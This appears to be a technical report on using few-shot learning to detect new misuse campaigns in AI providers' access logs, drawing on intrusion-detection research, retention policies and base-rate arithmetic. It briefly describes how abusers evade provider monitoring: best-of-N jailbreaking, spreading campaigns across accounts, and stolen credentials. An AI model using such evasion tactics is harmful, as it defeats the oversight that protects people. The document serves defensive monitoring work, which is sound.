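# Few-shot detection of new misuse in AI access logs, and whether intrusion-detection methods transfer to it

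## What a model-access log records and what a few-shot detector must do

Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, log their customers' requests and search the logs for misuse. Few-shot detection methods use machine learning to recognise a new class of events from a handful of labelled examples. Network security researchers have applied them for several years to intrusion detection, which means spotting attacks in computer traffic. It is not yet known whether these methods also work on logs of AI use. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that runs such a detector on a provider's logs, so the evidence has to come from related tests, theory and the companies' own reports.

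Suppose a provider's investigators have found five accounts engaged in a harmful activity they have not seen before. For example, the accounts might ask innocent-looking questions about one piece of industrial software, in an order that only makes sense as preparation for a break-in. The investigators suspect that other accounts belong to the same misuse campaign, meaning a series of requests, from one or more accounts, that serves one forbidden purpose. They want to find those accounts among perhaps a million customers.

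### One record, field by field

A model-access log is the provider's record of requests to a model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out models from several companies through a service called Bedrock, publishes the format of one such log in *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. That log is the customer's own copy and is off by default, but other providers' records probably look similar.

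| Field | What it holds | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The time of the request | Metadata |
| Account and region | The paying account and the cloud region that handled the call | Metadata |
| Caller identity | The user or role inside the account that sent the request | Metadata |
| Request number and operation | A unique identifier and the type of call | Metadata |
| Model | The model that answered | Metadata |
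| Token counts | The length of prompt and reply in tokens, the word fragments that models process (25 in and 150 out in AWS's sample) | Metadata |
| Caller's tags | Optional labels, such as a team name | Metadata, written by the caller |
| Request body | The prompt, up to 100 KB in the record itself | Content |
| Response body | The model's reply, with the same limit | Content |

The AWS record has no field for a network address or a payment card. Providers can hold such data elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, counts account information, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customer content. It also stores data derived from content, such as the outputs of the classifiers that screen prompts for policy violations. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes many more derived fields for companies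 that build applications on language models. One is the number of tokens per character, since disguised text tends to break into many rare tokens. Another is the distance between a prompt's embedding and those of ordinary past queries. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. The paper is a position paper that argues for collecting these signals but does not test them.

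The purpose of the five accounts shows only in the content of their prompts. Their metadata, such as timestamps and token counts, might look like that of any engineer's accounts, unless one script runs all five and produces the same timing pattern in each.

### What providers do not keep

Content is also the first part of the log to be deleted. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for requests made through its API, the interface by which customers' software calls the model. If a classifier flags a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. Anthropic's developer documentation, *API and data retention*, describes a stricter default, under which the company keeps conversation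 content only for its most capable models and for features that need storage. Under either policy, investigators who discover a campaign in its sixth week usually cannot read the conversations from its first week. The exception for flagged text is of limited help, because existing classifiers are likely to have missed a new kind of misuse.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider stores no prompts or replies after answering. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, and OpenAI keeps audit logs of administrative events, such as the creation of access keys.

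Both companies came to regard this as too little for their strongest models. From June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for models it designates as especially capable. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by pointing to attacks that become visible only across many requests. OpenAI took a different approach in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing zero-retention checks evaluate each interaction individually, and previews a system in which software looks across related interactions while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive an alert's category and severity but no text. Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which activity data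 can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff.

These arrangements suit an existing detector but seem to suit few-shot detection less well, because someone has to read and label the first examples, and the provider's staff cannot do so for such customers unless the customer chooses to share the text. If the five known accounts belong to ordinary customers and the sixth belongs to a customer with a zero-retention contract, the provider must either search for the sixth account by metadata or run the new detector inside that customer's storage.

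### Prompt, session, account, group

The smallest unit a detector can score is a single prompt, which works when the request is obviously harmful. It fails for what Anthropic calls best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, each of which may look merely clumsy on its own, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards.

A session groups the requests of one conversation or one sitting. Analysts often have to reconstruct sessions. The AWS record, for example, includes a caller and a time but no conversation number. Even a correctly reconstructed session can be too narrow to reveal misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, on a user who asks about the weaknesses of a company's software in one conversation and about remote access,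 or what security tools can detect, in another. A detector must score the whole account to connect the two conversations.

Scoring whole accounts also has problems. Anthropic reports misuse that involves stolen business credentials. In such an account, the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's legitimate ones, so an average over the account obscures both. An operator can also spread a campaign thinly over many accounts. A detector then has to score a group of accounts, so someone must first decide which ones belong together, for instance because they share a payment card or have similarly worded prompts. Similar wording can also group legitimate users, such as students working on the same assignment.

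The choice of unit also determines how many examples the investigators have. Five accounts provide five examples for an account detector and one for a group detector, but they may provide several thousand for a prompt detector, most of them harmless in isolation.

### Four approaches to detection

Signature detection compares traffic with a list of patterns defined in advance as bad. If the five accounts share an unusual phrase, an analyst can write a rule for it and search the log the same day, but a campaign that rewords its prompts will escape the rule. Axelsson writes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that such systems detect known attacks promptly and efficiently but have difficulty with unknown ones and need frequent updates.

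Anomaly detection learns what ordinary traffic looks like and flags whatever departs from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. Chou and Jiang (2020), in *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection*, give this as the reason defenders often use it against novel attacks. But unusual customers are common and mostly honest, and an alert doesn't show what kind of attack, if any, lies behind it. Axelsson adds that a patient attacker can train the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal. A pure anomaly detector also makes no use of the five accounts in the example.

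Supervised detection uses labelled examples, ideally a great many. A program adjusts its parameters until it separates known attacks from benign traffic, and then generalises to new traffic. Roszeitis, Jüttner and Buchmann (2026) note in *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* that this requires labelled samples of every attack class the program should recognise, while benign traffic dominates the available data. With only five samples, an ordinary classifier can separate them perfectly from everything else using a coincidental feature, such as a shared country of registration.

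Few-shot detection is meant to make up for the missing examples by drawing on data from other attacks. In one common design, the developer trains a model on many known attack classes so that its embeddings place similar traffic close together, then represents a new class by its prototype, the average embedding of the few labelled examples. A new item counts as a member if it lies near enough to the prototype. Researchers describe their tests as n-way k-shot, with n classes and k labelled examples of each. Roszeitis and colleagues reviewed 21 such studies from 2022 to 2026 and found that "few" meant anything from one to 20 samples, most often five. The provider also has five examples, but its task differs from the usual n-way test, in which every item belongs to one of the n classes, typically five to eight. Almost every account in a provider's log belongs to no campaign, and the detector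 must avoid flagging those accounts.

### The first example and the ones after it

Few-shot detection starts only after somebody has found the first examples of a campaign. Network researchers separate it quite strictly from first discovery. Roszeitis and colleagues, for instance, excluded one study from their review because it dealt with zero-day attacks, for which defenders have no prior examples. Finding the first members of a campaign depends on anomaly detectors, human investigators, outside tips and luck. Recognising more members once k examples exist is a narrower problem, and probably an easier one. A good score on it is not evidence that the same system would have noticed the campaign in the first place.

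The five accounts that investigators found first are probably the campaign's most careless ones, where someone reused a card or wrote a prompt too bluntly, rather than a random sample. A detector that learns from them may be good at finding carelessness. If one operator copied all five from a single script, they also provide little more information than one account would. Laboratory tests avoid both problems by drawing k examples at random from a labelled dataset, so their results somewhat overstate how well a detector would work in practice.

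### How to score a detector

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. AUC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen benign case, and guessing yields 0.5.

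Precision and F1 depend on how many attacks the test contains. For example, one detector might flag 90% of attacks and 1% of benign cases. On a test set with 100 of each, it raises 90 correct alarms and one false one, for a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. The same detector does far worse below, where only the mix of cases changes. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is misleadingly high when attacks are rare. If one account in 10,000 is bad, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

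### The base rate

Suppose the provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them belong to the campaign. The detector finds 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 accounts, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are correct, and F1 falls from 0.94 to about 0.02.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With base rate b (the share of all cases that are attacks), detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

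precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. For half of all alarms to be correct, f must fall to roughly b times d, here 0.009%.

| False-alarm rate | Benign accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.009% | about 90 | 50% |
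| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% |

A higher detection rate would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector caught all 100 campaign accounts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, that share would rise only to 1.0%.

Axelsson made this argument for computer networks in 2000. He imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two intrusions, each touching ten records, for a base rate of 0.002%. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate as low as 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a detection rate of 70%, 58% are genuine. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, counting the ten records of an intrusion as one event, the security officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and soon stops checking them. Axelsson thought most people would lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, but he based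 this on research on industrial plants because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

An AI provider has options that Axelsson's lone officer did not. It can put the 10,089 flagged accounts through a slower second check. If that check also passes 90% of the real cases and 1% of the benign ones, 81 real and about 100 benign accounts remain. This assumes that the two checks err independently, which is doubtful, because a security firm testing its own software may well fool both. The provider can also narrow the search. If all 100 campaign accounts are among 20,000 that share some trait with the known five, the original detector raises 90 correct alarms and 199 false ones, so 31% are correct, but the search misses any campaign account without the trait. Finally, the provider can wait before responding, although the campaign continues in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies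 for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that include such a delay, and it restates the detection problem for users instead of records.

A high AUC can hide a large number of false positives. If a detector ranks 1% of benign accounts above every campaign account and the other 99% below, its AUC is 0.99, but 9,999 benign accounts still rank ahead of the first campaign account.

A small test set can also hide a false-alarm rate that is too high. If a detector raises no false alarms on 10,000 benign cases, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.03%, more than three times the 0.009% that the example requires. To show that the rate is below 0.009% with the same confidence, the tester would need about 33,000 benign cases with no false alarms.

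## How few-shot intrusion detectors learn a new attack

A few-shot detector learns mostly from well-documented older attacks, before the new attack appears. In network security, the process turns raw packets into a label. The main methods differ in how they train the encoder, the neural network that turns a traffic record into an embedding, and in how they use the few labelled examples.

### From packets to embeddings

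A network carries data in small chunks called packets, each with a header that names its sender and receiver. *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (Zhao, Di Monda et al., 2026) describes a typical pipeline. Software first sorts the packets into flows. Two packets belong to the same flow if they share five header values: the two network addresses, the two port numbers (which identify the programs at each end) and the protocol. A flow is roughly one exchange between two programs. The software keeps only the first few packets of each flow, so that the detector can raise an alarm before the exchange ends, and records a few features of each packet, such as its length and direction. With ten packets and four features, a flow becomes a table of 40 numbers. The software fills the empty rows of short flows with zeros and rescales all the values to between 0 and 1.

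Few-shot intrusion detectors differ in the features they use. *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) describes each network flow by 28 or 72 features, depending on the dataset. *Few-shot network intrusion detection method based on multi-domain fusion and cross-attention* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses packet bytes but masks the network addresses, so that the encoder can't learn which machine sent the attacks in the recording, which is useless on any other network. Account numbers and payment cards cause the same problem in a model-access log. They help an investigator link accounts, but an encoder that relied on them would be no help in detecting the next campaign.

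The encoder then turns the table into an embedding. In 10 of the 21 studies that Roszeitis and colleagues reviewed, the detector uses a convolutional neural network, a design from image recognition that detects local patterns. A detector can also work without an encoder. *DEA-IDS*, a study of intrusion detection for connected and medical devices, includes a baseline that averages 44 standardised flow features for each class and assigns new traffic to the class with the nearest average. A provider could try the same method on account statistics in an afternoon, and any more elaborate detector should beat it.

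### Practice in episodes

Most few-shot methods train the encoder in episodes, small practice tasks that imitate the arrival of new classes. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose n classes at random from the training data.
2. Draw k labelled examples of each class. These form the support set.
3. Draw further examples of the same classes. These form the query set.
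4. Classify the queries using only the support set, and measure the error.
5. Adjust the encoder to reduce that error, then start again with other classes.

Because the classes change from one episode to the next, the encoder has to learn to place similar items close together whatever the classes are, rather than learn one fixed set of labels. Researchers test this by holding back whole classes from training. In *A Biological Immunity-Based Neuro Prototype for Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Character Embedding*, for example, the training and test tasks have no classes in common. Each task also involves separating normal traffic from a single type of attack, which is closer to a provider's problem than telling five attacks apart.

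Episodes need many classes more than they need many examples. In one image experiment, Snell and colleagues had 4,800 classes of handwritten characters and put 60 in each episode. They found that training with more classes per episode than the test will contain helps, perhaps because the encoder then has to make finer distinctions. Training with the same k as in the test usually helped too. Intrusion datasets have far fewer classes. The two that Wilkie and colleagues used contain four and 11 types of attack. There are 462 ways to choose five attacks from 11, but all 462 combinations draw on the same 11 attacks, so an encoder could probably still memorise them.

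### Prototypical networks

If f is the encoder and x₁ to xₖ are the k support examples of class c, a prototypical network computes the prototype, or average embedding, of the class as

p(c) = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₖ)) / k.

For a new item x, the network measures the squared distance d² between f(x) and every prototype, then converts the distances into probabilities with a function called softmax:

P(c | x) = exp(−d²(f(x), p(c))) / Σ exp(−d²(f(x), p(j))), where the sum runs over all classes j.

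The class with the nearest prototype gets the highest probability. During training, the loss for each query is −log P of its true class, and the developer adjusts the encoder to reduce the average loss.

Suppose the encoder produces embeddings of only two numbers, and investigators have three examples of misuse, at (4,1), (5,1) and (6,1), and three of benign use, at (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3). The misuse prototype is (5,1) and the benign prototype is (1,2). A new account has the embedding (3,1). Its squared distance to the misuse prototype is 2² + 0² = 4, and to the benign prototype 2² + 1² = 5. The probability of misuse is therefore

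e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

If this were a training query, the loss would be 0.31 if the account's true label was misuse and 1.31 if it was benign. The encoder would need a larger correction in the benign case.

The boundary between the two classes in this example is the line 8x − 2y = 21, where x and y are the two numbers of the embedding. Snell and colleagues show that squared distances always produce a linear boundary, however complicated the encoder. A rule this simple can't easily fit coincidences in three examples. They also found that squared Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two embeddings. This may matter for prompts, because engineers commonly compare text embeddings by cosine similarity.

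Snell and colleagues point out that the softmax formula corresponds to a model in which every class is equally common, so 0.73 overstates the chance that the account is misusing the model when misuse is rare. If one account in 10,000 belongs to the campaign, the odds of e to 1 in favour of misuse must be multiplied by 1/9,999, which lowers the probability from 73% to about 0.03%. An account exactly at the misuse prototype would still have a misuse probability of 99.96%, because it lies much further from the benign prototype. These numbers also assume that both classes scatter around their prototypes in round clouds of the same width, which three examples cannot confirm.

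### Siamese and triplet networks

A Siamese network embeds pairs of items with the same encoder, and its training loss depends on whether the two items belong to the same class. If they do, the loss is the squared distance between their embeddings, so training pulls the embeddings together. If they belong to different classes, the loss is (m − d)² when the distance d between their embeddings is smaller than a chosen margin m, and zero otherwise, so training pushes the embeddings apart until the distance is at least m.

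Wilkie and colleagues consider this too strict for network traffic, because it pulls a whole class towards a single point although benign traffic, and even one kind of attack, can look quite varied. They use a triplet network instead. A triplet consists of an anchor a, a positive example p from the same class and a negative example n from another class. The loss is

L = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m).

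The triplet loss is zero when the anchor is closer to the positive example than to the negative one by at least the margin. It depends only on relative distances, so a class can remain spread out.

In the worked example, the anchor could be (4,1), the positive example (6,1) and the negative example (1,1), with a margin of 0.5. The positive example is 2 from the anchor and the negative example is 3 from it, so the loss is max(0, 2 − 3 + 0.5) = 0 and this triplet doesn't change the encoder. If the account at (3,1) turns out to be benign and is used as the negative example instead, it is only 1 from the anchor. The loss is then 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and training will push that account away from the misuse examples.

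Most triplets soon become as uninformative as the one with zero loss, so the choice of triplets matters. Wilkie and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- Batch-all mining averages the loss over every valid triplet in a batch of training data.
- Batch-hard mining takes, for each anchor, the furthest positive example and the nearest negative one.
- Semi-hard mining takes the hardest triplet in which the positive example is still closer than the negative one.

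On the CICIDS2017 dataset, batch-hard mining consistently did worst, and batch-all mining usually did slightly better than semi-hard. One plausible reason is that the hardest triplets often contain an unusual or wrongly labelled example, and one such example matters a lot when there are only ten examples.

Even a rare attack yields many triplets. Ten attack examples and 10,000 benign ones yield 900,000 triplets with an attack as the anchor, although these contain no more information about the attack than the ten examples do. Training batches contain roughly equal numbers of examples from each class, since a batch drawn at random would often be entirely benign.

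To classify a new item, the detector finds its nearest labelled neighbours and takes a majority vote. Wilkie and colleagues deliberately keep the classes imbalanced, drawing neighbours from the few attack examples and all 10,000 benign ones. When they used a balanced set instead, with ten examples of each attack, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.03% to 27%. The majority rule also limits a provider with five known misuse accounts to nine neighbours, because five votes are not a majority of ten.

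This method trains the network directly on the few examples of each attack, together with plenty of benign traffic, instead of using episodes. It therefore needs no library of other attacks, which would suit a provider who has investigated only a few campaigns. Wilkie and colleagues suggest that an operator could later add a new attack without retraining, by putting its labelled examples among the possible neighbours. Their tests do not measure how well this works, because the network had trained on every attack class that they scored. They also did not compare the method with prototypical networks and MAML, arguing that those methods make different assumptions about the data.

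### MAML

Prototypical networks keep the encoder fixed when a new attack arrives. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which changes the model's parameters instead. MAML trains the starting values θ so that one or a few small corrections are enough to learn a new task.

Training has an inner and an outer step. The inner step adapts the parameters to the support set of one practice task:

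θ′ = θ − α · (gradient of the support loss at θ).

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The outer step then tests the adapted parameters θ′ on the query sets of several tasks and corrects the starting values:

θ ← θ − β · (gradient, with respect to θ, of the summed query losses at θ′).

As an example, a detector has one parameter, currently θ = 1, and trains on one practice task with support loss (θ − 4)² and query loss (θ − 5)². The losses differ because a few examples never represent a class exactly. The gradient of the support loss at θ = 1 is −6, so with α = 0.25 the inner step moves the parameter to 2.5. The query loss falls from 16 to 6.25. The outer step uses the gradient of this query loss with respect to the starting value. Raising the starting value slightly raises the adapted value by half as much, so the outer gradient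 is 2 · (2.5 − 5) · 0.5 = −2.5. With β = 0.1, the starting value moves from 1 to 1.25. The training program then discards the adapted value and starts the next task from 1.25.

The factor 0.5 comes from differentiating through the inner step, which Finn and colleagues call a gradient through a gradient. Computing it in a network with millions of parameters requires an additional pass through the model. They also tried an approximation that leaves this factor out and needs less computation. In the example, it would give an outer gradient of −5.

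MAML works with almost any model that learns by gradient descent, and four of the 21 studies in the review by Roszeitis and colleagues use it. Zhao and colleagues reject it for intrusion detection because it requires a lot of computation and adapts slowly. MAML also gives up an advantage of a fixed encoder, which lets a provider compute one embedding per account in advance and compare a million of them with each new prototype. After an inner step of MAML, the old embeddings are out of date, so the adapted model has to process the original records of all the accounts again, and the provider may have deleted the prompts by then. Both MAML and episodic training also depend on the new attack resembling the practice tasks in the relevant respects, which is doubtful for a new kind of misuse.

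### Adding attacks without forgetting the old ones

A neural network trained only on the latest attack campaign tends to lose its ability to recognise earlier ones. Class-incremental learning is meant to prevent this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the detector starts with benign traffic and a set of well-documented attacks, then receives a few examples of new attacks at each later stage. A new copy of the encoder is first trained on a small stored memory of the older classes, with penalties for classification errors and for deviating from the previous encoder's outputs. Its parameters are then fixed, and a simple classifier learns to separate the embeddings of all the old and new classes. The new attacks do not affect the encoder at this stage, but representative examples of them are then added to the memory. A provider that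 copied this design would have to store prompts from old campaigns for as long as it wanted to recognise them, within the retention limits it has promised its customers.

Synthetic examples can also enlarge a small support set. Zhao and colleagues filter out examples that look mislabelled, estimate the mean and spread of a new attack's embeddings, and draw artificial embeddings from the resulting bell-shaped distribution. The spread is hard to estimate from so few examples. In the worked example, all three misuse accounts have 1 as their second number, so the estimated spread in that direction is zero, and every artificial account would also have exactly 1 there. Zhao and colleagues therefore borrow part of the spread from similar, better-documented classes. Other researchers generate artificial traffic instead of embeddings. One study that Roszeitis and colleagues reviewed uses a diffusion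 model, the technique behind many image generators. Neither approach can supply a variant of the attack that differs from both the few real examples and the classes it borrows from.

### When the right answer is "none of these"

All the classifiers described so far choose among the classes they know. The softmax probabilities for those classes add up to 1, so the formula cannot represent an item that belongs to none of them. An account at (20,1) is far from everything in the worked example, but the formula gives it a misuse probability that equals 1 to more than 50 decimal places, because its squared distance is 225 to the misuse prototype and 362 to the benign one. An honest customer with unusual behavior would therefore trigger an alarm if their account lay even slightly nearer to the misuse prototype than to the benign one.

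*Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes closed-set classification, where test items come only from the classes seen in training, from open-set classification, where other classes also appear. Open-set classifiers usually use a threshold to reject items from those other classes. *UDFS* (2025), a method for encrypted traffic, finds the prototype nearest to an item and accepts its class only if the distance is below a limit for that class. Otherwise it labels the item "unknown". Each limit starts as a percentile of the distances between the training examples and their own prototype, and the method then tightens it for classes that are hard to tell apart.

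With a limit of 6 on the squared distance, the worked example would still label the account at (3,1) as misuse and would reject the one at (20,1). But three examples provide little basis for choosing 6. The largest squared distance between a known misuse account and its prototype is 1, and a limit of 1 would reject the account at (3,1) too. The examples also lie artificially close to the prototype because it is their average. Averaging only the other two examples raises the squared distance between (4,1) and the prototype from 1 to 2.25. *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition* (2021) criticises earlier prototype methods for this dependence on carefully tuned thresholds.

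Liu and colleagues train the model to reject items from unknown classes. In each episode, they add items to the query set from classes absent from the support set, and penalise confident predictions on them. With two known classes, the ideal output for such an item is 50% for each. This trains the encoder to leave some space around the known classes, at least to the extent that the added classes resemble the unknown ones that appear later.

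How well thresholds work seems to depend heavily on the embedding. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, classified encrypted traffic from ordinary applications. At the same acceptance rate for known applications, a limit on the distance to the prototype wrongly accepted 34% of the unknown traffic, compared with 61% for a limit on the softmax probability. The distance rule worked better once they removed the training objectives meant to improve the embedding. Encoders that separated the known classes more clearly were worse at rejecting unknown ones. This result is awkward for few-shot detection, because developers train its encoders to separate classes.

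Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD*, obtained much worse results with malicious programs. They set the threshold to accept about 95% of samples from known malware families. The detector then rejected 5.1% of known samples and 4.5% of samples from families absent from training, so it detected unknown families no better than chance. They explain that classification depends on which prototype is nearest, while rejection depends on the distance to it, and an embedding can be good for one and poor for the other. Contrary to Sharma and colleagues, they found that measures of the classifier's uncertainty worked better than distances. Their encoder was poor even at recognising known families, so this is weak evidence about which rule to prefer, but it does show that adding a threshold to a prototype detector does not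 guarantee useful rejection. They also built their prototypes from many more examples per family than the five a provider might have.

A provider can avoid part of the problem by setting the threshold from benign accounts, of which it has plenty. It could drop the benign prototype, measure only the distance to the misuse prototype, and choose the threshold so that 0.009% of accounts from before the campaign fall within it. This controls the false-alarm rate, as long as ordinary use does not change much. The detection rate remains unknown, because the provider cannot tell from five accounts how far the campaign's other accounts lie from the misuse prototype.

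### What the ingredients become in a model-access log

The features carry over most easily. Token counts and timestamps can take the place of packet lengths and arrival times, and if the provider keeps prompts, a text encoder can turn them into embeddings. Combining thousands of requests into one embedding for an account is harder. Keeping only the first few requests, as network detectors do with packets, might miss a campaign that begins with harmless questions.

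AI access logs have no natural counterpart to the unit that an intrusion detector classifies, because no set of header values marks the requests that belong to one campaign. The choice of unit also affects training. If the unit is a group of accounts, every past campaign in the training data must provide several such groups.

The most serious gap is probably the lack of attack classes for training episodes. A provider would need dozens of past campaigns, each with enough labelled examples for a support set and a query set. No such public collection appears to exist, and a provider's internal files may be too few or too uneven. Lists of harmful prompts, sorted by topic or jailbreak technique, could be used instead to teach an encoder to distinguish kinds of harmful prompts, but they don't show how one operator's requests are related.

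Labels are also easier to get in network research. Chou and Jiang note that many intrusion datasets come from virtual machines or other simulated environments. CICIDS2017, for instance, covers five days and 21 network addresses. Researchers who stage an attack know which traffic belongs to it. An AI provider's investigators have to infer a customer's purpose from the requests, and the accounts labeled benign in their data probably include some with misuse that nobody has noticed.

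| Ingredient | In network intrusion detection | In a model-access log | Ready equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow features | Packet lengths and directions, or statistics of the whole flow | Token counts, timing and prompt embeddings | Yes for single requests with stored prompts, only partly for accounts |
| Attack classes for training episodes | Recorded attack types, four and 11 in the datasets of Wilkie and colleagues | Past misuse campaigns with several labelled members each | **No** |
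| Benign class | Ordinary traffic, often from a small simulated network | Very varied customers, some of them undetected misusers | Partly |
| Unit of decision | One flow, defined by five header values | A prompt, session, account or group of accounts | **No** |
| Source of labels | Often researchers who staged the attacks | Investigators who judge the requests afterwards | **No** |

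## Tests on recorded network and web traffic

Researchers test few-shot intrusion detectors on recorded network traffic with the attacks labeled. The detectors usually score well, but their scores depend heavily on the recording, and it is unclear whether they would do as well on another network. Tests on web server logs are closer to the problem an AI provider faces, because web requests, like prompts, contain text that the sender wrote.

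### What the published studies report

Roszeitis and colleagues searched three scientific databases for papers on few-shot intrusion detectors published between January 2022 and August 2026. The search returned 1,358 records. A keyword filter reduced these to 162, and removing duplicates left 124. Of those, 34 had appeared in a journal or conference that met the review's quality standard, and a manual check left 21. One person did all the screening. The quality standard relies partly on citation counts, so it may have excluded good recent work.

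Fifteen of the 21 studies report F1, and 12 of these reach at least 0.900 on at least one dataset. But on CICIDS2017, the most popular benchmark, F1 ranges from 0.673 to 0.995. According to the review, the study with the lowest score used two samples per class. The study with the highest did not report how many it used. Scores for the same detector can also vary a lot between datasets. FS3, which is meant for internet-connected devices, scored 0.980 on a dataset with two classes and 0.596 on another with five.

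Roszeitis and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset affects the scores at least as much as the choice of method. They could not check the scores, because most of the studies provide no source code. They also found no study that trains a detector on one dataset and tests it on another, so the studies they reviewed don't show how these detectors would perform on an unfamiliar network.

### Ten samples of each attack

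Wilkie and colleagues report enough detail to work out what their scores would mean in practice. They split each dataset in half, kept one half for testing, and drew samples from the other. Each sample contained 10,000 benign flows and 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 flows of each attack. They repeated this ten times, tuning and training the detector afresh each time, and averaged the results. In the simpler version of the test, the detector only had to decide whether a flow was benign or malicious.

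With ten samples of each attack, the triplet network reached a macro F1 of 0.951 on CICIDS2017 and 0.987 on Lycos2017. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign traffic, and a high benign F1 is easy to reach when most traffic is benign. The detection rate, the share of attacks caught, is more informative. The paper doesn't report it, but it can be calculated from balanced recall, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign flows let through. On CICIDS2017, balanced recall is 0.918 and the false-alarm rate is 0.01%, so the detection rate is 2 × 0.918 − 0.9999, or about 84%.

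The table gives the same calculation for two anomaly detectors from the same test. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary traffic, and flags traffic it reconstructs badly. DAE-LR is a variant of the autoencoder. The last column applies Bayes' theorem to a log in which one case in 10,000 is an attack.

| Detector | Dataset | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that would be right |
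|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet network | CICIDS2017 | 84% | 0.01% | about 45% |
| Triplet network | Lycos2017 | 97% | 0.15% | 6% |
| Autoencoder | CICIDS2017 | 59% | 0.79% | 0.7% |
| Autoencoder | Lycos2017 | 46% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| DAE-LR | CICIDS2017 | 54% | 0.26% | 2% |
| DAE-LR | Lycos2017 | 43% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The share estimated at 45% could be anywhere from 36% to 63%, because the paper rounds the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. Still, a few labelled attacks clearly help. The triplet network catches more attacks than the anomaly detectors and raises far fewer false alarms, even though Wilkie and colleagues also used the labelled attacks to tune the anomaly detectors' settings.

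With 20 or more samples per attack, the triplet network had the highest macro F1 on both datasets, except at 40 samples on CICIDS2017, where DAE-LR scored slightly higher. At ten samples, an earlier detector called RENOIR scored marginally higher on Lycos2017 (0.988 against 0.987) but raised more than four times as many false alarms.

Adding attack samples raised the false-alarm rate, from 0.01% with ten samples per attack to 0.19% with 160 on CICIDS2017, and from 0.15% to 0.58% on Lycos2017. The voting rule is probably the reason, since each added attack sample is another neighbour that can outvote the benign ones. Adding benign samples lowered the rate. With 160 samples per attack on CICIDS2017, going from 1,000 to 20,000 benign flows cut false alarms from 0.46% to 0.006%, while the detection rate fell only from about 87% to 84%. This is encouraging for AI providers, which have plenty of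 benign accounts. A false-alarm rate of 0.006% would also meet the requirement in the earlier example of a million accounts, where half of all alarms are correct at a rate of 0.009%.

However, a provider would be unwise to expect such a rate on its own logs. Port scans and two kinds of flooding make up 92% of the attack flows in Lycos2017, and all three produce large amounts of repetitive traffic. Botnet traffic and cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a malicious script in a web page, make up 0.3%, so a detector could miss both and still catch more than 99% of the attack flows. Wilkie and colleagues also left out the rarest attacks, such as SQL injection, because a handful of test cases would have made the results too noisy. This is sensible for an experiment, but it means the few-shot test omits the attacks for which few examples exist.

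Averages over ten runs can also hide failures. With 40 samples per attack on CICIDS2017, the triplet network's macro F1 dropped to 0.861, well below its score with 20 samples (0.956) or 80 (0.961). The F1, recall and precision at 40 samples closely match what would result if two of the ten runs had flagged nothing and the other eight had gone normally, though this is only an inference from the averages. An investigator with one set of examples gets only one run, and would have to notice such a failure.

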